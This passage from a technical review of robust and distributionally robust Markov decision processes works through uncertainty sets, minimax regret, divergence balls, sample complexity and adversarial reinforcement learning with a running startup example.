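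In Grand-Clément's three-state example, choosing at random guaranteed a return of 2.37 because one of the two actions always led to the good state. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can choose separately for each action, so it can send both to the bad state and the guarantee drops to 0. Keeping the link between the actions avoids this loss, but the best policy may then have to randomise, whereas sa-rectangular sets always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary.

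Memory improved the guarantee in that example, but Grand-Clément proves that it gives no advantage when an s-rectangular set is convex and closed. Making the example's set convex would add the model in which each action reaches the good state half the time. If the adversary chose that model, the agent would have nothing useful to learn.

Iyengar also proves that an adversary gains nothing against a stationary policy by choosing a new model at each step, as mentioned in the first section. The robust value of a stationary policy is therefore a lower bound both under static uncertainty and when the model changes at every step within the set.

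### Sets built from data

The guarantee depends on p* being in P, which a designer usually can't verify directly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) replaces this condition with a statistical one. It uses a recorded history of the process to construct a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. The policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value with confidence 1 − β. At β = 0.05, the bound would be valid for about 95 in 100 data sets, which doesn't mean that 95% of episodes exceed it.

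In the startup problem, suppose the designer has watched ten ventures, of which six succeeded. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, 0.6 ± 1.96√(0.24/n), is rough for so few observations, but it gives a range for p of about 0.3 to 0.9. The worst case is again p = 0.3, and the cautious action has the best worst-case value, about 0.6. If 60 out of 100 ventures succeeded, the interval narrows to about 0.5 to 0.7, and the middle action has the best worst-case value, about 2.

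In larger problems, the confidence level has to apply to the whole model. Iyengar builds a region for each state and action using relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If there are 100 state-action pairs, each region has a confidence level of 95% and the errors are independent, the chance that every region contains its true distribution is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A joint level of 95% requires about 99.95% for each pair, which widens the regions and lowers the guaranteed return.

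Confidence regions can also protect more than necessary. Grand-Clément states that the return is at least as likely to meet its bound as the region is to contain the true model. It can be more likely because some models outside the region are harmless. For example, if the region runs from 0.3 to 0.9 and the true p is 0.95, the cautious action still earns 1.9, above its bound of 0.6.

A more direct approach is to maximise the return that a policy achieves with a chosen probability, which is called the percentile criterion. It is non-convex and hard to optimise, so researchers often approximate it with a robust MDP over a confidence region. Lobo and colleagues point to evidence that these regions are often very large and lead to overly conservative policies.

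### Conservatism

In the startup problem, the cautious action earns 0.2 more than the middle action at p = 0.3, but 1.6 less at p = 0.6 and 3.4 less at p = 0.9. If p = 0.3 is very unlikely, the 0.2 gain is small compared with what the cautious action gives up at the other two values.

One reply is that the designer chose to include p = 0.3. Without it, the middle action is best, with a worst case of 2.8, so the choice of set plays the same role as the choice of weights in soft-robust training. This reply is fair if the designer has grounds for a narrower set, such as more data. But some of the conservatism comes from rectangularity, which can add models the designer never considered possible.

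Suppose a task has two stages that each normally give a reward of 10, but a bad stage leads to a state that gives only 2. The designer knows that at most one stage can be bad, so the true worst total is 12. A rectangular set treats the stages independently, so it also contains the model in which both are bad, and its worst total is 4. A planner using the rectangular set would therefore choose a guaranteed reward of 8 over the task, even though the task always gives at least 12.

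The gap grows with the number of stages. With ten stages and at most one bad, the true worst total is 92 and the rectangular one is 20. The rectangular figure is still a valid lower bound, because enlarging a set cannot raise its minimum, but relying on it can lead the agent to turn down a better option.

### Limiting the number of deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) addresses this problem by limiting the adversary to at most D deviations from the nominal parameters. Each state has its own nominal parameters and set of possible deviations. Setting D = 0 gives ordinary planning, and a large enough D gives the rectangular problem.

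The problem has two versions. In the non-adaptive version, the adversary chooses up to D states and fixes their parameters before the process starts. This matches static uncertainty, but finding the best policy is NP-hard even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment between two points. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for standard types of uncertainty set.

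In the adaptive version, the adversary decides at each stage whether to use part of its budget, and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The planner then adds the remaining budget d to the state and works backwards from the end:

v_t(s, d) = max over a of min{value of a under the nominal parameters with d left, value of a under the worst deviation with d − 1 left}

If d = 0, only the nominal value counts. In the two-stage example, the second stage is worth 10 with no budget left and 2 with one deviation left. At the first stage with d = 1, the adversary can save its deviation, which gives 10 + 2, or use it, which gives 2 + 10. Either way, the total is 12, which is correct. With d = 2, it can make both stages bad, and the total is 4. The running time grows in proportion to D, so the method remains practical.

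Grand-Clément questions the assumption that the agent can see deviations. An agent normally observes only the next state, and it can rarely tell from one state which distribution produced it. Mannor and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when a deviation comes with a visible signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or when it produces outcomes that are almost impossible under the nominal parameters. A slight change in friction meets neither condition.

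To choose D, they assume that stages deviate independently with known probabilities that add up to A. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviations is then at most

A + ⅓ log(1/δ)(1 + √(1 + 18A/log(1/δ)))

For 100 stages with a 2% chance of deviation each, A is 2. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives 6.6, so a budget of six deviations covers at least 95% of runs. The rectangular model allows all 100 stages to deviate. The budget calculation fails if the deviations have a common cause, such as a wrong estimate of a robot's mass, which affects every stage at once.

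Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive version on a simulated shop that orders stock each day for 100 days. About ten customers normally arrive per day, but on random days there is a rush of 20. With a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy performed about as well as the optimal policy for the actual probability of a rush, and better than both the nominal policy and the fully rectangular one. The rushes were independent, as the theory assumes.

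### Other non-rectangular sets

Later work has looked for other kinds of coupling that keep the problem tractable. Grand-Clément discusses factor models, in which the transition probabilities for every state and action are mixtures, with known weights, of a few shared but uncertain distributions called factors. A change in one factor can affect many states, so the uncertainty set is generally not rectangular.

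If the rewards don't depend on the next state, this coupling doesn't change the worst-case return, which is the same as for the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the factor model. This is because the worst choice for each factor puts as much probability as possible on next states with low values, and that choice is the same for every state and action. If the rewards depend on the next state, the worst factor can differ from one state to another, and evaluating a single policy is NP-hard even with one factor.

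Grand-Clément notes that several other tractable classes are equivalent to rectangular sets in the same way, and suggests that using rectangular sets directly may be easier. The worst case in these classes is no less pessimistic than in the corresponding rectangular set. The adaptive budget makes it less pessimistic, but assumes that the agent can see deviations.

### Minimax regret

Another response to conservatism is to change what the adversary minimises. The regret of a policy under model p is the same quantity as the sim-to-real gap in the previous section, with p as the real environment:

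regret(π, p) = max over π′ of J_p(π′) − J_p(π)

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. A model in which every policy does badly therefore has little influence on the choice. The regrets in the startup problem are as follows.

| Action | Regret at p = 0.3 | at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.6 |
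| Middle | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

If the agent must commit to one of the three actions, minimax regret selects the middle one. The cautious action, which was the worst-case choice, has the highest maximum regret because it misses most of the gain at p = 0.9. Randomising between the risky action, taken 36% of the time, and the middle one lowers the maximum regret further, to about 1.8.

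Computing regret over many steps is harder than computing a worst-case return, because the benchmark changes with the model. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) studies problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. It derives a Bellman equation for a policy's regret and uses it in a dynamic programming algorithm that is exact when the uncertainties are independent. For coupled uncertainties, the method plans with options, which are policies that run for several steps, and uses extra computation to find better solutions.

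Minimax regret does not guarantee the highest possible worst-case return. The middle action's worst case is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the cautious one. The randomised policy does much worse, with an average loss of about 1.2 at p = 0.3. A bound on regret only limits how far a policy falls short of the best one for the same model, so if even the best policy does badly there, low regret does not prevent a low return. This matters when the return must stay above a minimum, such as the amount of money that keeps a company solvent.

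The minimax-regret choice can also depend on options the agent would never take. Suppose a fourth action yields +18 on success and −42 on failure. Its expected payoff is 12 at p = 0.9, −6 at p = 0.6 and −24 at p = 0.3. Its largest regret is 24.6, so minimax regret rejects it. However, it raises the benchmark at p = 0.9 from 8 to 12, which increases the middle action's largest regret to 6.8. The risky action's largest regret is still 4.6, so minimax regret now selects the risky action. The worst-case objective selects the cautious action with or without the fourth option.

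## What does distributional robustness add?

A designer may know which models are possible but have only partial information about their probabilities, for example that p is 0.6 or higher in at least four ventures out of five. For such cases, Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proposed maximising the average return under the least favourable distribution over models consistent with the designer's knowledge.

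Many recent papers use "distributionally robust" differently. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on robust MDPs, and *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers every model whose next-state distributions lie within a given distance of the nominal ones. Here the unknown distribution is over next states, and there is no distribution over models. The objective is the ordinary worst-case one, with a ball around the nominal model as its uncertainty set.

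Xu and Mannor's objective gives a lower bound on a return averaged over models, so the return on a single model can fall below it. A bound over a ball of models, by contrast, holds for every model in the ball.

### Nested confidence sets

Xu and Mannor describe partial knowledge with a sequence of nested sets of models, each with its own confidence level. In the startup problem, a designer might be certain that p is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, at least 80% confident that it is 0.6 or 0.9, and at least 30% confident that it is 0.9. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, write this kind of ambiguity set as all distributions μ over models with

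μ(O₁) ≥ α₁, μ(O₂) ≥ α₂, …, μ(Oₙ) = 1

where each set contains the one before it. In the example, O₁ contains only 0.9, O₂ adds 0.6 and O₃ adds 0.3, with levels of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.

All three actions earn more when p is higher, so the least favourable distribution gives the high values as little probability as the constraints permit. It puts 0.3 on p = 0.9, 0.5 on 0.6 and 0.2 on 0.3, which makes the average p 0.63. The risky action then averages 2.6, the middle one 3.04 and the cautious one 1.26. The middle action is best under this distribution, whereas the cautious one was best under the worst model.

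Another way to get these figures is to find an action's worst payoff in each set and take a weighted average:

Σ (αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁) × (worst payoff over the models in Oᵢ), with α₀ = 0

For the middle action, this is 0.3 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 3.04. The objective becomes the worst-case objective if the designer knows only the outermost set, and the nominal training objective if the designer has full confidence in a single model. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) places nested sets between the Bayesian and robust approaches because they use prior information without giving it a Bayesian interpretation.

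The designer still has to supply the confidence levels, but rough ones are enough in this example. Suppose the designer has no particular confidence in p = 0.9. The cautious action then becomes best only if the designer's confidence that p is 0.6 or 0.9 falls below about 11%.

### The reduction to an ordinary robust problem

Xu and Mannor show that their problem reduces to a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set, which a planner can solve in polynomial time under mild conditions. Yu and Xu extend the result to other ambiguity sets with an argument in three steps:

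1. They assume that the parameters of different states are independent and that no run visits a state twice. Under these conditions, as in the soft-robust section, the average return under μ equals the return of the average model.
2. They collect the average models of all the distributions in the ambiguity set and show that these form a convex, closed and bounded set.
3. Because the states are independent, this new set is rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation gives the best policy.

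In the startup problem, the average models are those with p between 0.63 and 0.9. The confidence levels have therefore narrowed the original range, which started at 0.3, and ordinary worst-case planning on the narrower range selects the middle action.

Grand-Clément points out that the reduction also works in the other direction. Any rectangular robust MDP becomes a distributionally robust one if each distribution in the ambiguity set puts all its probability on one model. The two frameworks therefore cover the same problems when the set of average models is convex and closed. Nested sets add a way to turn partial knowledge into a smaller uncertainty set. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) presents this use of distributional information as an attempt to overcome the conservatism of robust MDPs.

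### States that a run visits more than once

Most processes return to earlier states. Like Derman and colleagues, Yu and Xu handle this by assuming resampled uncertainty, meaning that the parameters are drawn again at each visit. They consider two versions of an infinite run, one in which the distribution behind these draws stays the same and one in which it can change at each step. Grand-Clément proves that both versions have the same optimal value and that a stationary policy attains it.

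Yu and Xu acknowledge that a model in which nature fixes the parameters once is attractive for statistical reasons, but note that it is generally hard to solve. They suggest using their computed value as a lower bound on the value of that model. The bound is valid if nature picks one model from the set of average models and keeps it, because an adversary that can choose again at every visit is at least as strong.

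The value computed by the reduction is not a guarantee if the model is drawn at random once and then stays fixed, as with a robot whose mass is unknown but constant. In the two-state process from the soft-robust section, with the reward in state 2, the average model overestimates the return as 0.5 instead of 0.405. If the ambiguity set contains only that example's distribution over models, the reduction also gives 0.5. Grand-Clément notes that the static version, with one fixed model, is in general intractable even with only two possible models whose probabilities are known.

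### Other ambiguity sets over models

Nested sets describe a single cluster of likely models well, but they are less suited to a distribution with several clusters. Yu and Xu therefore also allow disjoint sets, as long as every pair of sets is either disjoint or nested. For example, if a machine comes from one of two factories with different failure rates, the designer can draw a set around each rate and bound the probability of each set. Yu and Xu also allow limits on the mean, the variance and the average deviation from a reference value.

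A limit on the variance does not change the result by itself, because only the average model affects the result. For any permitted average model, a distribution that puts all its probability on that model has zero variance and satisfies the limit. A designer who wants protection against a wide spread of outcomes needs a different objective.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) combines limits on moments, such as the mean, with limits on the statistical distance from observed data. Moment limits can encode structural knowledge that a set based only on data would ignore. More data improves the estimated moments without making the optimisation problem larger. Solving a sequence of one-stage convex problems gives the policy.

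Grand-Clément works out the case of a Wasserstein ball around N sampled models. The uncertainty set consists of every average that can be reached by shifting the samples, with a typical shift of at most a radius α. With samples of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and a radius of 0.1, the average p ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.5, the middle action earns 2, the cautious one 1 and the risky one 0. This has the same effect as soft-robust training with equal weights and a safety margin of 0.1 on the average model.

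Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to an agent that performs several tasks without being told which one it currently faces. They group the tasks and maximise the expected return under the worst belief about the groups within an ambiguity set. This is meant to avoid the overly conservative policies that come from preparing for the single worst task.

### Balls around the nominal next-state distribution

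In the more recent use of "distributionally robust", the designer starts with a nominal distribution p over next states for each state and action, and includes in the uncertainty set every distribution q within distance σ of p. Four measures of distance are common.

| Ball | Distance of q from p | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|q(s′) − p(s′)\| | the amount of probability that moves |
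| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ q(s′) log(q(s′)/p(s′)) | the average log-ratio of new to old probability |
| Chi-square | Σ (q(s′) − p(s′))²/p(s′) | squared changes, which count for more on rare outcomes |
| Wasserstein | least total of (probability moved × distance moved) | the cost of turning p into q |

The Wasserstein distance also requires the designer to choose how to measure the distance between states, whereas the other three depend only on the probabilities.

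Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its mean value is 9. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability from the good state to the bad one, which lowers the mean value to 8. To include the same distribution, a KL ball needs a radius of about 0.044 and a chi-square ball needs about 0.111. A Wasserstein ball needs a radius of 1 if the distance between the two states equals the difference in their values.

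The four balls are therefore equally conservative in this problem. Adding a third state worth −100 makes them differ. In the table below, the nominal model gives this state a probability of either 0 or 0.001, with the 0.001 taken from the probability of the state worth 10.

| Ball | Radius | Worst value, two states | With −100 at probability 0 | With −100 at probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
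| Total variation | 0.1 | 8 | −2 | −2.11 |
| KL | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 6.57 |
| Chi-square | 0.111 | 8 | 8 | 7.37 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7.89 |

Under total variation, the adversary moves the full 0.1 of probability to the new state, even if the nominal model gives that state zero probability. The KL and chi-square distances are infinite when the adversary's distribution q gives any probability to a state that the nominal distribution p excludes, so the worst-case value under either distance stays at 8. If the state's nominal probability is 0.001, the KL adversary can raise it to about 0.02.

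The Wasserstein ball includes distributions that reach the third state. Its worst value stays at 8 because moving probability a distance of 110 uses up 11 times as much of the radius as moving it 10. This result depends on how the designer measures distance. If all states are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is the same as total variation, and a radius of 0.1 gives a worst value of −2.

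### Dual formulas

Each robust Bellman update has to find the worst distribution in the ball, which means searching over as many probabilities as there are states. A dual formula replaces this search with one over a single number. For the KL ball it is

min over q of Σ q(s′)v(s′) = max over λ > 0 of { −λ log Σ p(s′)e^(−v(s′)/λ) − λσ }

where v(s′) is the value of the next state. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−v(s′)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low-value states gain probability, and a smaller λ makes the shift stronger.

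In the two-state example, the best λ is about 12.3. The sum inside the logarithm is then 0.5, so the first term is about 8.55. Subtracting the second term, about 0.55, gives 8. The factor for the bad state is 2.25 times the factor for the good one, which raises the odds of the bad state against the good one from 1:9 to 1:4. A state with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero whatever the factor.

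Shi and colleagues use similar formulas for the other two divergences, which they take from Iyengar. In these formulas, [v] stands for the values after a cap at some level c, so that anything above c counts as c:

- Total variation: max over c of { mean of [v] − σ(c − lowest value) }
- Chi-square: max over c of { mean of [v] − √(σ × variance of [v]) }

The means and the variance are those of the nominal distribution. In the example, the best cap is 10. The total variation formula gives 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and the chi-square formula gives 9 − √(0.111 × 9) = 8. Adding the state worth −100 lowers the total variation result to 9 − 0.1 × 110 = −2.

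The KL and chi-square formulas contain only averages under the nominal distribution, so a learner can estimate them from nominal samples. The total variation formula also contains the lowest value over all states, including any that the nominal model never reaches.

### Outcomes that the nominal model excludes

With a KL or chi-square ball, anything impossible in the simulator is also impossible in the robust problem. If a drone simulator has no rotor failures, increasing the radius will not prepare the policy for one. The designer has to give the failure some nominal probability first, as in the last column of the table.

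The same problem can arise when the nominal model is estimated from data. An outcome with a true probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 independent observations. If it never appears, its estimated probability is zero, and every model in a KL ball around that estimate also gives it zero probability.

Total variation has the opposite weakness. It allows a jump from any state to the worst state in the problem, even if no physical process could cause it. A drone hovering at 100 metres could hit the ground at the next step with probability σ. If the radius σ is 0.1, the chance of avoiding such a jump for ten steps is 35%. A planner that uses this set may give up a lot of return to protect against events that can't happen.

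A Wasserstein ball can avoid both weaknesses if its distance reflects the physics. For example, if the distance is measured between physical positions, a small radius covers a fall from the edge of a cliff but allows very little probability of a fall from far inland. The designer therefore has to choose a suitable distance as well as a radius.

### Choosing the radius

A radius measured in one divergence isn't comparable to a radius measured in another. In the startup problem with a nominal p of 0.9, a larger radius lowers the worst p in the ball, and the best action changes when that p falls below 2/3 and again when it falls below 1/3.

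| Best action | Worst p in the ball | Total variation radius | KL radius | Chi-square radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | above 2/3 | below 0.23 | below 0.20 | below 0.60 |
| Middle | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 0.20 to 0.93 | 0.60 to 3.57 |
| Cautious | below 1/3 | above 0.57 | above 0.93 | above 3.57 |

A radius of 0.5, for instance, leads to the risky action under chi-square but to the middle action under total variation and KL.

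If the nominal model comes from data recorded in the deployment environment, statistics can suggest a radius. A standard inequality for n independent observations of one state and action, with S possible next states, puts the true distribution within a total variation distance of

½ √(2 log((2^S − 2)/δ)/n)

of the observed frequencies, with probability at least 1 − δ. With five next states and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.18 for 100 observations and 0.018 for 10,000.

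The shape of the ball also affects how high a return it can guarantee. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) therefore designs its sets to give the highest guaranteed return at a chosen confidence level. For example, if two next states have the same value, moving probability between them doesn't change the expected return, so the set can be wide in that direction without lowering the guarantee.

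The designer can't set the radius this way using data from a simulator. More simulated transitions help estimate the simulator's own probabilities more accurately, but they contain no information about how far those probabilities are from the real ones. The designer has to find that distance from measurements on the real system or assume it.

### How much data a robust policy needs

Shi and colleagues ask whether learning a robust policy requires more samples than learning a standard one. Their learner draws N next states for every state and action from a simulator of the nominal model. It estimates the nominal probabilities from the observed frequencies, then repeatedly applies the robust Bellman equation, using a dual formula to compute the inner minimum. The goal is a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible robust value from every starting state. Rewards lie between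 0 and 1.

The table gives the total number of samples that suffices, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The last column compares each figure with ordinary reinforcement learning at γ = 0.99.

| Objective | Samples | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation ball | SA/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ}ε²) | about 1/10 at σ = 0.1 |
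| Chi-square ball | SA(1 + σ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | about 100 at σ = 1 |

For total variation, Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound over almost the whole range of radii, so no method can do much better. For chi-square, the upper and lower bounds match when σ is around 1. At other radii, the gap between them depends on 1/(1 − γ). Earlier upper bounds for both balls grew with the square of the number of states.

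Total variation makes learning easier because it shrinks the differences in value between states. The adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at any step, so no state can be much better than the worst one. Shi and colleagues show that robust values differ by at most 1/(γ max{1 − γ, σ}). At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, that is about 10, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Values in a narrower range take less data to estimate, but the range is narrower because the objective is more pessimistic and gives good states less weight.

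With a chi-square ball, rare outcomes can strongly affect the robust value. At σ = 1, the adversary can raise an outcome's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.01. Such an outcome appears about once in 10,000 samples, and estimating its probability accurately takes many more samples than that.

The lower bound for chi-square also grows in proportion to σ for radii above roughly 1/(1 − γ)³, which is one million at γ = 0.99. The chi-square distance from p can't exceed 1/p_min − 1, where p_min is the smallest positive nominal probability, so such a radius matters only if some outcomes have nominal probabilities below about one in a million.

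The results extend to recorded data if the data set covers every state-action pair. The factor SA then becomes 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of records that belong to the rarest pair. With 1,000 pairs and equal coverage, the bound does not change. If the rarest pair makes up only 1 in 100,000 records, the bound is 100 times larger.

These figures are the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy for a given ball around the nominal model. They don't include any data needed to show that the real environment lies in the ball.

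### Learning by acting in the nominal environment

A learner that can't reset its simulator to any state has to get there by acting. *ORVIT* (2025) defines the standard measure for this setting. The agent runs K episodes in the nominal environment and chooses a policy πₖ for each one. Its robust regret is

Regret(K) = Σ (best robust value − robust value of πₖ)

summed over the K episodes. This differs from the minimax regret of the previous section, which compares a policy with the best one for the same model. If robust regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

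This is impossible in some problems. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) studies support shift, where the worst-case model leads to states that the nominal model never reaches, so the agent gets no data about them however long it trains. The paper proves that in at least one problem with a total variation ball, every online algorithm has regret proportional to K. The proof concerns games with several agents, but the obstacle also exists with a single agent.

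Suppose the unreachable state in the earlier example has two buttons, one leading to a value of 0 and the other to −100. An agent that chooses the right button has a robust value of 8, and one that chooses the wrong button has −2. Training never reaches the state, so the agent can only guess. Compared with always choosing the right button, guessing loses an average of 5 per episode, or 5,000 over 1,000 episodes. The sample bounds of Shi and colleagues avoid this problem because they assume a simulator that can start an episode in that state, where the agent can try both buttons.

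The same paper shows that with several agents, even without support shift, the regret in some long-horizon games must grow with the number of joint actions, which is almost ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

Where learning is possible, recent algorithms do achieve regret of order √K. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) proves a bound of

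(1 + βe^(H/β)√S)(CSAH + H√(CSAK))

up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, β is a parameter of the robust objective and C is a further constant. The proof adds up an uncertainty term for each state and action, which shrinks as training visits accumulate. It weights these terms by how often the worst-case model visits each state, so the bound is useful only if training reaches the states that matter in the worst case.

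The exponential factor can also make the bound very weak. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with rewards of at most 1, and S, A and C are all 1. The regret can't exceed 100 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound improves on this trivial limit after about 75,000 episodes at β = 100, and after almost 50 billion at β = 10.

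## What does training against a learned adversary guarantee?

Robust planning computes the worst-case model or distribution at every update. This is rarely practical for a walking robot with a neural-network policy and continuous states, so adversarial training uses a learned adversary to search for it instead.

### A game between two learners

The usual setting is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step, both players observe the state s. The agent draws an action a from its policy π, the opponent draws an action b from its policy ν, and the next state depends on both. The agent receives the reward r(s, a, b) and the opponent receives −r(s, a, b). If J(π, ν) is the agent's return, its objective is

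max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

While one player's policy stays fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP, so each can learn with a standard algorithm. In the startup problem, the opponent's action could be to set p to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If a floor has more friction than the simulator assumed, for example, the effect is like a force at the foot that opposes its motion. They therefore train the agent against an opponent that applies forces to chosen points on its body:

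1. Both players start with random policies.
2. The opponent's policy stays fixed while the agent plays batches of episodes against it and improves its own policy.
3. The agent's policy stays fixed while the opponent does the same, with the rewards reversed.
4. The second and third steps repeat for a set number of rounds.

The opponent has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise adapt to a single pattern of pushes. Both players used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in each update.

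Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starts and compared them with TRPO policies trained without an opponent. The table gives the returns of the best policies, with standard deviations.

| Task | Where the opponent pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
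| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

With adversarial training, the best policy's reward was 7–8% higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The average reward over all 50 policies was higher with adversarial training on all four of the harder tasks. On Hopper, results varied much less between runs.

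To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues froze the policies and trained new opponents against them. They also changed body mass in four tasks and friction in three. The adversarially trained policies generally kept higher returns, while the ordinary ones lost much of their return when friction changed.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain depends on the opponent learning, because it included no policy trained under random pushes. The mass tests also made changes that the opponent could not make during training. On Hopper and Walker2d, the opponent pushed the feet, but the tests changed the mass of the torso. The policies coped well with these changes, but even an exact solution of the game would not have guaranteed that.

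### Opponents that alter actions

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), the opponent influences the agent's actions, so it needs no control over the simulator's physics. The designer sets the opponent's strength with a single number, α.

In the probabilistic version, the opponent's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step, like an occasional sudden push. In the noisy version, the system carries out (1 − α)a + αb at every step, where a is the agent's action and b is the opponent's. This is closer to a constant force, such as extra weight. If motor commands range from −1 to 1 and α is 0.1, the opponent can change a command of 0.5 to any value between 0.35 and 0.55.

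The probabilistic version favours situations in which one bad action does little harm. Suppose a robot can cross a ledge for a reward of 10 or take a longer path for 8. The ledge takes five steps, and a wrong action at any step causes a fall, with a reward of −100. Wrong actions on the longer path do no harm. At α = 0.01, the chance of a fall is 4.9% and the ledge's average reward is 4.6, so the longer path is better. At α = 0.001, the ledge's average reward rises to 9.5, so the ledge is better.

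In the startup problem, this version never changes the decision, because there is only one step and an override gives the same payoff whichever action the agent chose. With p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the risky action is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 7.38 and is still best. It loses 4 on average if p is really 0.3, so training against overrides doesn't always protect the agent from errors in its model.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version always has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. The noisy version may require a randomised policy. For example, suppose α is 0.5, commands range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the absolute value of the executed command. The opponent can cancel any predictable command a by choosing −a, which leaves a reward of 0. An agent that chooses 1 or −1 with equal odds earns 0.5 on average whatever the opponent does.

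For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues also give an algorithm that converges to the value of the game. Each round, it finds the agent's best response to the current opponent, then moves the opponent's policy a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful action in each state. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 when η = 1 and 0.99 when η = 0.1. The proof assumes exact computation, and they describe the neural-network version as a heuristic.

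They tuned that version on Hopper and used the same settings on other MuJoCo tasks. Training with either form of interference beat ordinary training on most tasks, even in tests without disturbances. On Hopper, the probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training.

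### The guarantee at equilibrium

A pair of policies (π*, ν*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its policy alone:

J(π, ν*) ≤ J(π*, ν*) ≤ J(π*, ν) for every π and ν

The right-hand inequality means that the policy π* earns at least the equilibrium value on average against every opponent with the same powers as ν*. The left-hand inequality means that no other policy guarantees a higher average return, because every other policy earns at most the equilibrium value against ν*.

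If π* is stationary, the floor holds even against opponents with memory, because they face an ordinary MDP, in which memory gives no advantage. The floor also covers natural disturbances within the opponent's powers, such as gusts that act on the same points with no more than the permitted force. It doesn't cover stronger pushes, pushes elsewhere on the body or false sensor readings.

### Opponents that miss the worst case

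The floor of a policy is its lowest return over all permitted opponents. Training produces one particular opponent, ν̂, and

J(π, ν̂) ≥ min over ν of J(π, ν)

The return against a trained opponent is therefore an upper bound on the floor, whereas a safety guarantee needs a lower bound.

Suppose the opponent in the startup problem tries p = 0.9 and p = 0.6 but never finds p = 0.3. It settles on 0.6, and the agent responds with the middle action, which earns 2.8. The opponent has no reason to return to 0.9, where the middle action earns 5.2. Since neither player changes its choice, training appears to have converged with a floor of 2.8, but the middle action's true floor is 0.4, at p = 0.3.

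The cautious action has a floor of 0.6, so the floor of the agent's choice is only 0.2 below the best one. However, the reported floor is 2.4 too high. If the opponent had stayed at p = 0.9, the agent would have chosen the risky action, with a reported floor of 8 and a true floor of −4.

### Updates that fail to reach an equilibrium

Alternating updates can also cycle. In Grand-Clément's three-state example, if the agent always uses the same action, the opponent picks the model in which that action leads to the bad state. The agent then switches to the other action, the opponent switches models, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops, the agent's policy guarantees only 0, although choosing between the two actions at random would guarantee 2.37.

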